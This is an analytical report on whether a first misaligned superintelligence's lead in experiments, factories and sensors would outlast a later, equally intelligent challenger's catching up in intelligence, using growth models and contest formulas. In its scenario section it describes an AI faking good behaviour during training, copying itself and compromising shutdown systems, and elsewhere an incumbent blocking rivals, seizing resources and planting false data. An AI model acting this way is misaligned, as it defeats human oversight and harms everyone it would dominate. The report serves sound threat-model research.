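# Would a first AI's head start in experiments, factories and sensors outlast its lead in intelligence?

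## What the question is and why it matters

Artificial superintelligence usually means an AI system that outperforms people at nearly every kind of task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly at the AI company Google DeepMind, sets a demanding standard. The system would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so in at most a tenth of the time.

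Much of the writing on superintelligence concerns who builds it first and what the winner can do with the lead. A narrower question is how long the first system would keep an advantage after another matches its intelligence. By then the first will have had time to run experiments, build factories and install instruments, and the second will have none of these. How long that difference would matter depends as much on how long experiments and construction take as on AI.

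### The scenario

In the most worrying version, a developer trains a system that ends up with aims its makers did not intend (a "misaligned" system), and nobody notices in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how this could happen. Human evaluators currently spot bad behaviour and train it away, which works only as long as they can recognise it. A more capable system could fake good behaviour during training. By the time anyone found out, it might have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems that should shut it down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats this kind of loss of control as one of the less familiar dangers of an arms race between states.

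Some time later, another group builds a comparably intelligent system that does pursue what its makers want. The hope is that it could help people recover what they lost.

In this report, the incumbent is the first AI system to reach a high level of capability, together with whoever supports it. It has been acting in the physical world since then. The challenger is a later system that is equally intelligent but starts with less.

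The scenario only makes sense if people cannot dislodge the incumbent with the means they have, but others besides the incumbent still own chips and factories. People would not need a challenger if they could still switch the incumbent off, and they could not build one if it already controlled every data centre.

Judging by the record so far, a latecomer could plausibly match the leader's intelligence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that the top American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% by February 2025. But those figures compare software, and neither model was trying to stop the other from existing. They also don't show how fast a latecomer could match a rival's factories.

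The answer affects how much anyone should count on a second chance. If the first system's physical advantage fades within months of a challenger's arrival, a mistake with the first system is terrible but perhaps recoverable, and it makes sense to prepare for the recovery, for instance by spreading control of chips, laboratories and power stations among many owners. If the advantage lasts for decades, nearly everything depends on getting the first system right. A durable advantage would also help a well-aligned first system protect against a later rogue one, because factories work equally well whatever their owner wants.

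MacAskill and Moorhouse raise a related worry about people who seize power with the help of mid-level AI. A later superintelligence may not help restore the balance, most obviously because those same people will control it. The scenario in this report avoids that problem by assuming that the challenger is on the right side. The challenger is also as intelligent as the first AI, but it may still have too few resources to win.

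### Why equal intelligence need not mean equal power

Intelligence is, roughly, skill at choosing actions. What those actions achieve also depends on the resources available. For example, a chess player who starts without one rook is at a disadvantage against an equally skilled opponent.

Physical stock is whatever an actor has accumulated by acting in the world, and it comes in three kinds:

- **Experimental data** are the results of trials already run. A gardener's notebook of which seeds came up in which soil, over ten springs, is a small example.
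- **Built plant** covers factories, machines and energy supply. A bakery with its ovens installed and its power connected is built plant.
- **Deployed sensors** are instruments already in place and recording, such as a rain gauge in a field.

Genewein and colleagues list limits that would bind any superintelligence, and three of these apply to experiments, factories and sensors. The physical world runs in real time, so an experiment on an organism or an economy can't be sped up unless a simulation is precise enough to replace it. Moving matter takes time and energy. An agent can predict and control the world only as well as its finite measurements allow. The first AI faced these limits too, but it has already put in some of the time needed to run experiments, build factories and gather measurements. Other limits on the list, such as the speed of light and the theorems of logic, give neither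 the first AI nor a later rival an advantage.

How much a head start in experiments, factories and sensors matters depends on what the first AI and its challenger are competing over. If they are competing to find better algorithms, only a lead in computer chips matters much. In war, the head start may matter more. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses a view on which military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. The paper uses this view to cast doubt on the idea that a lead in AI would bring domination. But the view also implies that a challenger with equal intelligence and a tenth of the drones would be much weaker than the first AI.

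This gap between thinking and doing is already partly visible in late 2026. AI systems are very strong at mathematics and software. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, and the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Computers can do most of the checking in work like this. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

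Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 researchers in the US and UK. The researchers said AI saved them about seven hours a week, yet nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes laboratory robots that work around the clock on everything from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, though the title indicates that graduate students still have to fix them.

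This evidence shows where the bottleneck is for present systems working with laboratories that people designed for human use. It is much less clear how much that bottleneck would limit a far more capable system, since a better experimenter might need far fewer experiments.

### The persistence argument

The case for a lasting advantage is short enough to write out as premises.

1. Physical stock matters to power: an actor with much more of it can do things that an equally intelligent actor cannot.
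2. Building up the stock takes time that intelligence cannot remove.
3. The challenger cannot get the stock, or an adequate substitute, some other way.
4. The incumbent does not stand still, and it does not lose what it has.

If all four premises hold, the challenger stays weaker for some time after it matches the first AI in intelligence. The argument doesn't include an estimate of how long, which is the question here. The premises are also matters of degree, and one can be true of a chip factory but false of a dataset. The first AI would then keep its advantage in chips but lose it in data.

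Testing the first premise means finding a sensible measure of the lead and asking which assets a challenger could do without. An incumbent with a thousand times as much steel as a challenger is not a thousand times as powerful. A gap in any asset matters only if it leaves the challenger with too little for its particular goal.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that technological progress often has to wait for experiments that researchers must run one after another or cannot easily speed up, such as drug trials in humans. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has listed such limits on what intelligence can do. Construction also takes time. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the research group Forethought roughly estimates that the AI industry needs about three months to train a new leading model, many months to bring a new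 chip technology into existing factories and produce a stock of chips, and years to build new chip factories.

MacAskill and Moorhouse nonetheless expect AI to deliver a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. They expect AI researchers to get more out of old data, simulate where simulation is good enough, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human labour on designing the most useful experiments. But progress can be ten times faster on average and still have a slowest step, and that step may be the one that matters for the challenger. How far premise 2 holds depends on three judgements: how quickly a challenger can repeat physical experiments, how far reasoning and simulation can replace them, and how long it takes to match the first AI's factories, power and robots.

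Premise 3 looks the shakiest, at least if history is a guide. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers several objections to the idea that a leading country could leave everyone else behind, and finds the objection that rivals could copy the leader fairly convincing. Copying a discovery is easier than making it, and it seems unrealistic to keep every chip or robot away from rivals who could take it apart.

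But that argument concerns countries full of competing firms that want to sell things. A misaligned incumbent may sell nothing, and Forethought expects leakage to be less of a problem for a single company than for a country, because a company is better coordinated. So the history of nations catching up probably makes the challenger's position look better than it is. The premise depends on what a latecomer can copy, trade for or do without, and on whether the incumbent's sensors and machines have gathered any data that nobody can gather later, such as measurements of last year's rainfall.

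Premise 4 depends on whether a head start shrinks or widens as both sides grow, and whether the incumbent can make a temporary lead permanent. The incumbent might grow very fast, particularly if machines come to build more machines without human labour, which writers call an industrial explosion. It might also suffer sabotage, run short of materials, or find that its old data are out of date because the world has changed.

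### Delay and defeat

An incumbent can be far ahead without being able to win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to win a "decisive strategic advantage". Under the 2014 definition that Forethought quotes, an actor has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

Whether an advantage is decisive depends on what others can do. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* explains that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may take much more than the power to destroy, since it might require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. If it does, an incumbent that could defeat everyone alive today but would lose to a challenger due in two years has no decisive advantage, unless it uses those two years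 to make sure the challenger never arrives.

An advantage can therefore last in two ways, which need separate arguments. In the first, the incumbent leaves the challenger alone. The challenger is behind only because experiments and construction take time, and it catches up once it has built enough. In the second, the incumbent uses that time to block the challenger. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the extreme case, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. An agency with a decisive technological lead could create a singleton by stopping others from catching up, and Bostrom thinks the resulting order might be stable for ever. The time it takes to build a factory would then no longer matter, because the agency would not let the challenger build one.

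Taking resources can have the same effect without any fighting. Forethought describes a hypothetical country that produces 90% of the world's output because its technology is ahead. Other countries catch up once it reaches the limits of what technology can do, unless it has already claimed the resources of the solar system, which would keep it ahead permanently.

People disagree about how easily a challenger's delay turns into defeat. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that, past a certain point, a leader could hold its lead indefinitely or even increase it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* objects that this kind of reasoning assumes that a temporary lead in speed becomes a permanent advantage. The objection is fair, because the length of the delay does not by itself determine the outcome. A challenger could survive a ten-year delay if the incumbent could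 not block it, but lose after a six-month delay if that gave the incumbent enough time to do so. Even if a challenger can copy any strategy the incumbent uses (the strategy-stealing assumption), the strategy may work only for whoever uses it first.

### A two-year illustration

Suppose the challenger matches the incumbent's intelligence two years late. Its supporters have an ordinary industrial base, with factories, power stations and laboratories like today's, but none of the new plants, data or sensors that the incumbent has added. The two-year gap is an illustrative assumption, not a forecast, and a reader who expects two months or ten years can use that instead.

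How much an incumbent can build in two years depends heavily on the asset. By Forethought's figures, two years is enough for about eight successive rounds of training a new AI model, but perhaps not for building one chip factory. The incumbent's largest lead might therefore be in software, where the challenger has by assumption already caught up, while its lead in chip factories might consist of a few unfinished plants. Its physical lead could be much larger if robots were already building robots. A stock of machines that doubled every six months would be sixteen times as large after two years, compared with twice as large if it doubled every two years.

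A challenger that is two years late might catch up in much less than two years, because it can see from the incumbent's example which projects were worth attempting. If the incumbent already holds the best sites and the suppliers' whole output, however, catching up might take far longer.

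## How to measure a head start and whether it shrinks

In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the best Chinese and American AI models at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. China Daily is a state newspaper, so some suspicion is fair, but both reports could be right because a gap measured in percent can shrink while the gap in months grows.

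We can measure an incumbent's lead in factories and data by stock or by time. On a graph of physical stock over time, the incumbent has one curve and the challenger has another that starts later. The vertical distance between the curves on a given day is the stock lead, either as a difference (the incumbent has 300 more power stations) or as a ratio (it has four times as many). The horizontal distance is the clock-time lead, which is how long the challenger will need to reach the stock the incumbent has now.

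The research group Epoch AI measures the gap between open and closed AI models in both time and capability. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed ones, or 8 points on Epoch's index of AI capability. The index has no natural zero, so a ratio of two scores would mean little, and percentages calculated from scores of this kind are less trustworthy for the same reason.

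The faster capabilities grow, the larger the ratio that a lead of a given number of months represents. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task, measured in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. In January 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 196 days over the whole record, but every 131 days since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025. With a seven-month lead, the leader can complete tasks 2.1 times as long as its rival can at METR's slower pace, and 3.1 times as long at the faster one. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that faster improvement in AI systems that improve themselves would widen the capability gap to a rival a few months behind, and make it more likely that the winner takes everything.

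The two distances can also move in opposite directions for a very long time. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, fitted curves to the spread of 25 major technologies across 139 countries over two centuries. Their method separates the horizontal gap between countries (how much later a technology arrived) from the vertical gap (how intensively people used it once it arrived). The horizontal gap between rich and poor countries narrowed. Comin (2016) notes that mobile phones and the internet reached both within very few years. But the vertical gap widened, so anyone who tracked only arrival dates would have wrongly thought the poorer countries were catching up. Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000.

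A common mistake is to quote a lead in one measure, such as time, and draw a conclusion about another, such as the number of factories. A challenger that builds its first robot factory only a year after the incumbent may still have far fewer factories.

### Kokotajlo's argument and its retraction

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made this mistake in 2019 and later explained it very clearly.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a modest lead in AI could be decisive even if development resembled the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo was replying to people who thought that no single AI project could dominate the world if progress was gradual and many projects shared in it, and accepted gradual progress for the sake of argument.

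Several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could probably have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo expresses such advantages in Elo ratings, the system chess players use, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above the whole world of 1910. If history now runs 10 to 100 times faster, a thirty-year lead then is equivalent to a lead of about four months to three years now. Technology projects often have leads that long. Kokotajlo concluded that there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

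The argument also depends on the leader keeping its lead while everything speeds up. Kokotajlo defended this step with a toy model in which each project decides whether to publish or hoard its discoveries. Everyone can use published discoveries, but only the discoverer can use hoarded ones. The project with the biggest hoard can use the most discoveries, so it makes new ones slightly faster, and its lead over the second-best project grows.

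Kokotajlo withdrew this step in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA means decisive strategic advantage). The model showed a growing lead in hoarded ideas, but the argument needed a lead in years.

The review explains the difference with two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them keeps growing, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. If both accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, they are 13.5 metres apart when the second car sets off and 58.5 metres apart five seconds later. By then the first car has travelled 2.6 times as far as the second, and that ratio falls towards 1 as they drive on. The lead therefore grows in metres, shrinks as a ratio and stays constant in seconds.

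The identical cars represent projects that keep all their discoveries to themselves. In practice, a project gets most of its ideas from other people. Kokotajlo imagines a leader that makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90% from public sources. In the car analogy, a strong wind provides 90% of the first car's acceleration and pushes the second car equally hard. The first car's lead then grows slightly in distance but shrinks a lot in time.

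Suppose a leader has 200 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is two years ahead. If public research then speeds up and the rival starts gaining 1,000 ideas a year, those 200 ideas amount to a lead of about ten weeks. Even if the leader has 300 secret ideas by then, it is less than four months ahead. It would need 2,000 to stay two years ahead.

On Kokotajlo's argument, a faster world reduces the lead needed to win, but it also shrinks a project's existing lead by the same proportion, so the two effects cancel out. A project that starts three years ahead, when it needs to be thirty years ahead, has a tenth of the lead it needs. After a tenfold acceleration, it is about four months ahead and needs three years, which is still a tenth. Kokotajlo writes that keeping the three-year lead throughout would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year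 one would have been in the twentieth century.

How much of the original case survives is disputed. One commenter asked whether the ability to dominate shouldn't depend on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might. Another suggested that spying and leaks may not speed up as much as research does, which would make hoarding easier than it used to be. Kokotajlo agreed but was unsure whether that would be enough, and still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably end up with a decisive advantage. So the retraction depends heavily on the 90%, because a leader's lead in time shrinks less the more of the progress it makes by itself and keeps to itself.

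Physical stock, such as a power station, can't be shared through publication the way knowledge can. The wind on the ramp represents shared knowledge well, and to some extent cheaper equipment that both sides can buy, but these do little to give the challenger finished factories. Kokotajlo's correction is therefore a strong reason to expect a lead in know-how to shrink, but a weaker reason to expect a lead in factories to shrink.

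A clock-time lead also depends on what the leader does next. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would look like if American companies slowed down AI development. Chinese companies get some of their capabilities from American ones, for instance by distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). If the American companies stopped, a rival seven months behind might not catch up in seven months, because it would have less to learn from. Likewise, a challenger that has stayed two years behind the incumbent by following it could need much longer than two years to catch up if the incumbent gave it nothing more to follow.

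### The two-year case under four growth laws

Suppose the incumbent and the challenger follow the same growth path, with the challenger two years behind, and neither copies nor obstructs the other. The clock-time lead is then two years by assumption. How the stock lead changes depends on the shape of the path.

| Growth law | Difference | Ratio | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | constant | falls towards 1 | two years |
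| Exponential | grows | constant | two years |
| Hyperbolic | grows ever faster | grows ever faster | two years |
| Saturating, separate ceilings | grows, then falls to zero | returns to 1 | two years, until both reach the ceiling |

**Linear growth** means adding the same amount every year, as a fixed network of weather stations adds records. If the incumbent starts two years before the challenger, and we count only what each has added since it began, the incumbent has three years' worth of records after the challenger's first year, a ratio of 3. The ratio falls to 1.2 after the challenger's tenth year (12 against 10) and to 1.04 after its fiftieth (52 against 50). The incumbent always stays two years' worth of records ahead, but by then that lead probably matters little.

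**Exponential growth** is the natural assumption once machines build more machines at a steady rate. With a doubling time of *d* years, a two-year head start gives the leader 2^(2/*d*) times the follower's production. Binder (2026) remarks in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that two years' lead in a doubling economy means four times the production, which assumes a doubling time of one year. That is roughly Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy that reinvests everything it makes. If it reinvests only half, Binder's estimate rises to 20 months, and the ratio falls to 2.3. With a doubling time of one month, the ratio would be about 17 million.

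The ratio between the two sides' production stays constant. An incumbent with four times the challenger's production will have 80% of their combined output after one year and after twenty. But the absolute difference grows. If both sides double every year, the incumbent is ahead by three times the original industrial base on the day the challenger starts, and by 96 times that base five years later.

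Binder's factor of four applies to an automated economy that is already growing at full speed, and growth would be slower in the early years. In Binder's model of the transition from today's economy, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Six years after starting, the incumbent would have four times today's supply, twice as much as a challenger following the same schedule two years behind.

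**Hyperbolic growth** is faster still, because the growth rate itself rises as the economy gets bigger. Once AI and robots do the work, output can pay for more labour, which produces more output. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's article on whether one country could outgrow the world, models this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. At t = 1/(kY₀) the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and output becomes infinite. Taking Y₀ = 1 and k = 0.1, the economy starts by growing at 10% a year and reaches that point after ten years. With the challenger starting in year two, this gives:

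| Years since the incumbent began | Incumbent's output | Challenger's output | Difference | Ratio | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2 years |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.43 | 0.57 | 1.4 | 2 years |
| 8 | 5.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2 | 2 years |
| 9 | 10.0 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3 | 2 years |
| 9.5 | 20.0 | 4.00 | 16.0 | 5 | 2 years |
| 9.9 | 100 | 4.76 | 95.2 | 21 | 2 years |

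The incumbent's lead looks manageable for eight years, then becomes unmanageable in the ninth and tenth. The challenger will also reach an output of 100, exactly two years after the incumbent did, but it is unclear what it can do in those two years against an opponent 21 times its size.

Davidson compares countries that differ in size rather than starting date, but under this equation the two differences are equivalent. An economy that starts 25% larger is on the same curve, two years further along, so greater size can make up for a later start. Davidson points out that countries which trade freely grow as one economy, so a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the rest if the rest traded with one another. In the example above, a coalition with three times the incumbent's original base would reach the vertical part of its curve a little over three years after starting.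 Even if it started two years after the incumbent, it would get there well before the incumbent did, as long as all its members had the technology and the incumbent did not interfere.

No real economy reaches infinite output. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that growth can become vertical only if the time each round of feedback takes shrinks toward zero. Bigger improvements per round are not enough if each round takes a fixed time. The article is about AI improving AI, but the same condition should hold for factories building factories. In the last row of the table, the incumbent's economy doubles about every 25 days, which is impossible if a factory takes longer than that to copy itself. But even if this limit held growth to one doubling a month, both sides would eventually grow at that pace, and the ratio between them would settle at 17 million, as in the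 exponential case.

Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow the world if its physical capital doubled every month. Davidson first thought growth that fast was unlikely soon after AI matches human workers, but wrote in a later note that it is more plausible if AI research has already gone through its own explosion.

**Saturating growth** occurs when a resource runs out or a technique reaches its limits. Suppose each side's output doubles every year until it reaches its own ceiling of 1,024 times the starting level. The incumbent reaches its ceiling in year ten, when the challenger is at 256. The challenger reaches 512 in year eleven and catches up in year twelve, so a gap of 768 times the starting level closes in two years. The challenger can catch up this way only if the ceilings are separate, so that the incumbent has not already taken the ore or sunlight the challenger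 needs.

Even then, the challenger has to survive until it catches up, and if growth is exponential or hyperbolic, the gap between them is largest just before the incumbent reaches its ceiling.

### What a larger stock is worth

Collecting more data often brings steeply diminishing returns. Suppose prediction error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power of −0.1, an exponent chosen only for illustration. An incumbent with four times the challenger's data would then have 4^(−0.1), or 0.87, times the challenger's error, which is only 13% less. Halving the error would take 1,024 times the data, and cutting it by about 81% would take 17 million times the data.

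Unlike knowledge, the output of finished goods grows roughly in proportion to inputs, so a factory complex with four times the machines and materials can make about four times the drones. An incumbent with a fourfold lead in every input could therefore have a large advantage in weapons but a barely noticeable one in knowledge.

Still, a 13% lower miss rate can be enough if there is a threshold to cross. A guidance system, for example, might be usable only when it misses less than 10% of the time. If the challenger's version misses 11% of the time, the incumbent's misses 9.6%, and only the incumbent has a working weapon. The challenger needs about 2.6 times its present data to reach the threshold, which takes about sixteen months if its data double every year. When there is a threshold, the lead is best measured in time, because the incumbent has the capability to itself for two years in total,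 regardless of how far it passes the threshold.

A direct fight is different again, because each side's chances depend on what the other brings. Economists describe such contests with formulas that turn the resources committed by each side into a probability of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two of them. In the first, the ratio of resources decides:

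p₁ = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

Here p₁ is the first side's chance of winning, C₁ and C₂ are the resources committed, and m sets how much a larger force counts for. In the second, the difference decides:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(s(C₂ − C₁)))

with s playing the role of m.

With m = 1, an incumbent with a fourfold lead wins 80% of the time, and with m = 3 it wins 98% of the time. An incumbent 4% ahead, as in the fifty-first year of the linear case, wins only 51% of the time with m = 1 and 53% with m = 3. But as m grows without limit, the formula approaches Lanchester's classic model of battle, in which the larger force is certain to win, however small its lead.

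The choice of formula also determines whether a lead lasts. Let both sides add 10 units a year, so that the incumbent is always 20 units ahead. By the ratio formula with m = 1, its chance of winning falls from 75% after the challenger's first year to 51% after the fiftieth. By the difference formula with s = 0.04, it stays at 69% for ever. Under exponential growth it is the other way round. The ratio formula leaves the incumbent's chances where they were, while the difference formula brings them ever closer to certainty as the gap widens. (It is doubtful, though, that one value of s would still fit once both sides were a thousand times larger.)

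Hirshleifer expects the ratio formula to suit an open battlefield where both sides are fully informed and weapons stay fully effective. He expects the difference formula to fit better where there are places to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired. A challenger scattered over many countries and data centres seems closer to the second case, and under the difference formula even a side that commits nothing has some chance of winning. In a later survey, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya find that all four of the ways theorists derive such formulas can support the ratio form. That is some reason to trust the form, but nobody knows the value of m for a war between AI systems, and the odds depend heavily on it. A fourfold lead gives a 90% chance of winning, the same as Kokotajlo's 400 Elo points, only if m is about 1.7.

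The formulas also depend on how much each side commits to the fight, which can be much less than it owns. If an incumbent has four times as many drones as the challenger but has to keep three-quarters of them at home to guard its factories and power lines, it meets the challenger with equal numbers.

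## Which assets a latecomer can copy, trade for or do without

A challenger may be able to copy some of the incumbent's assets, buy others and do without the rest. How fast it can run experiments or build factories matters only for assets it needs and cannot get in an easier way.

A firm with a profitable asset similarly wants to know whether its rivals can get one too. *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) argues that such an asset gives a lasting advantage only if rivals can't buy it, imitate it or find a substitute for it. The argument starts from the difference between stocks and flows, which the paper illustrates with a bathtub. The water is a firm's know-how, the tap is its current spending on research, and a leak is knowledge going out of date. The firm can open the tap wider in an instant, but the water still takes time to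 rise. Likewise, a challenger could match the incumbent's spending on power stations on its first day, but it would still have to wait for them to be built.

### What makes a stock hard to imitate

Dierickx and Cool list five properties that can make a stock hard to imitate, and they stress that many assets don't have them.

Time compression diseconomies are the rising cost, or falling yield, of building up the same stock in less time. Dierickx and Cool give the example of a British lord who tells an American visitor that a lawn as gorgeous as his takes good soil, good seed, and five centuries of daily watering and weekly mowing. They also doubt that students can learn as much in a one-year business degree as in a two-year one, even if the school doubles everything except the time. For an incumbent AI, a good example is a record of how a new type of battery performs over two years of use.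 A challenger that tests ten times as many batteries for two months will learn a lot about the first two months but perhaps very little about the second year.

Some assets are easier to add to when you already have a lot of them. Dierickx and Cool call this asset mass efficiency, and robots that build robots would be an extreme case. Catching up is harder still if growth requires a critical mass. If a robot factory needs a thousand robots to run, a challenger with a hundred has to rely on human workers until it gets the other nine hundred.

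One stock can also depend on another, which Dierickx and Cool call interconnectedness. Firms get many ideas for new products from their customers, so a firm without a large service network may find it harder to build up technical know-how. Chip engineers similarly refine their methods by trying them out in a working plant, so a challenger without an advanced chip plant would have fewer chips and also learn more slowly how to make them.

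Erosion usually helps the challenger. Suppose the incumbent starts 200,000 AI chips ahead, both sides then add chips at the same rate, and half of any stock wears out or becomes obsolete every two years. The gap falls to 100,000 after two years and 50,000 after four. In general, if each side's stock S changes at the rate

dS/dt = F − δS

where F is the inflow and δ the rate of decay, then the equal inflows cancel out and an initial gap D₀ shrinks to D₀e^(−δt) after time t. If nothing decayed, the gap would stay at 200,000 chips for ever. Dierickx and Cool point out an exception: a leader can keep its advantage in a fast-decaying asset if it can replace its losses more cheaply than its rivals can. An incumbent whose robots already build chip plants might be in that position.

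The fifth property is causal ambiguity, which means that even the owner may not know exactly what produced the asset. A chip plant's low defect rate, for instance, might depend on hundreds of settings that nobody has tested separately. This property probably matters least of the five between superintelligent rivals, because working out which settings matter is largely a problem of analysis, and the challenger is as good at analysis as the incumbent. The challenger would still need a plant, or data from one, to analyse.

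### Substitutes and prices

A challenger can sometimes make an asset irrelevant without matching it. Dierickx and Cool's example is the photocopier market, where Xerox had an extensive service network that a newcomer would have struggled to copy. Canon used its own research to design copiers that needed much less servicing, so customers had less use for Xerox's network.

Similarly, an incumbent might spend two years testing thousands of alloys to make a better gas turbine. A challenger that gets its electricity from solar panels doesn't need those results. But Canon needed its own stock of research before it could replace Xerox's service network, and a challenger that switches to solar power needs factories that make panels.

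The management scholar Jay Barney argued in 1986 that firms rarely profit just by buying a useful resource. In a well-functioning market, the price rises to roughly what the resource is worth to the buyer, so a firm comes out ahead only if it is lucky or knows something that others don't. Dierickx and Cool objected that firms can't buy some of their most important assets, such as a reputation for quality or the loyalty of dealers. Barney (1989), in *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, replied that this point extends his model rather than limiting it, since one can still compare the cost of building up an asset over many years with the value of the strategies that use it.

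Barney's point about information suggests that the incumbent would get better prices than the challenger. The incumbent could buy a failing chip plant from owners who didn't know what a superintelligence could do with it. By the time the challenger wanted a similar plant, its owners would have seen what the incumbent did and would charge more. But a challenger whose survival was at stake might pay ten times the normal price to get a plant a year earlier. Barney's comparison of cost and value would matter less to that challenger than whether a plant was for sale.

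Trust is one asset that might favour the challenger. Dierickx and Cool say a firm has to earn its customers' trust through a history of honest dealing. Once people discovered the incumbent was misaligned, governments and suppliers might refuse to work with it at any price, while the challenger's human supporters would still have their partners and allies.

### Copying data and taking over factories

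Data and designs are non-rival, which means that one actor can use them without leaving less for others. A single leak could therefore give a challenger everything the incumbent had learned from two years of experiments, which would end the incumbent's lead in data.

Factories are different because two owners cannot both have full use of the same one. A challenger can buy a factory from someone else, build one from a copied design or seize one of the incumbent's. Suppose the incumbent has four factories and the challenger has one. If the challenger builds or buys another, the ratio of the incumbent's factories to its own falls from 4 to 2. If it seizes one of the incumbent's, the ratio falls to 1.5, because the incumbent has also lost a factory. But a seized factory may be useless if it runs on software that the incumbent can switch off.

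A challenger that reverse-engineers a robot by taking it apart can learn how its parts fit together and what they are made of. It learns much less about how the factory made them, and almost nothing about the designs the incumbent tried and abandoned. Leaked files could include all of this.

Leaked data might also be false, particularly if the incumbent expects theft. The challenger could repeat a random sample of the experiments, which should expose widespread tampering but could easily miss a few well-chosen false results. If the incumbent falsified 100 results out of a million, repeating 1% of the experiments would turn up only one false result on average.

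Everything published before the two actors diverged is available to both, including textbooks, patents and public scientific archives such as the Protein Data Bank, which collects the structures of proteins. Leaving out this shared pool can make the incumbent's lead look much bigger than it is. Suppose the pool contains 100 units of useful data when the incumbent starts, other people publish 10 more each year, and the incumbent privately gathers 30 a year. After two years, the incumbent has 60 units of its own and the challenger has none. But the shared pool has grown to 120 units, so the incumbent can use 180 in total and the challenger 120, a ratio of 1.5.

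If the incumbent gathered 300 units a year instead, the ratio would be 6. The shared pool also helps only with questions somebody has already studied, so it would contain nothing about a material the incumbent was the first to make.

### How much would leak

Davidson's Forethought article on whether one country could outgrow the world gives the best case for expecting a leader's technology to spread. Countries such as Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century because they could adopt existing technologies. Even an announcement can help imitators. When OpenAI presented its reasoning model o1, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computation, and Davidson thinks this graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

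Davidson also expects much of the production to take place outside the leading country. A country that leads in AI would have plenty of cognitive labour, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials would be elsewhere. Its AI companies could earn the most by combining their AI with those foreign resources. In Davidson's example, American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to build advanced robots with existing German machines. Those robots then build the next generation in Germany, so the new industry stays spread around the world.

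A government could forbid such deals, but companies would have strong reasons to resist. A company that sells advanced technology abroad gets the revenue, while the whole country bears the loss of its lead, according to a footnote to Forethought's article. Davidson therefore thinks a country could stop its technology from spreading only with a large, well-coordinated effort, perhaps after a small group had seized power.

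A single AI system would not have this problem. It would suffer all the harm from any leak, so it could refuse every sale that helped a future rival more than it helped the incumbent. Fewer people could also leak its secrets. Kokotajlo recalls that England tried to keep early Industrial Revolution technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Know-how also leaks between firms without spies. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) explains that engineers often need unpublished, specialised know-how, and that engineers at competing firms are the most likely to have it. An AI that runs its own laboratories has no engineers who could ask a friend at a competitor for help.

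In a discussion below Forethought's article, Kokotajlo argued that eventually no humans would know the leader's secrets, so rivals would have nobody to bribe or recruit. Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but suspected that most technology spreads because companies sell products and publish results. A misaligned AI in the lead might not sell products or publish results.

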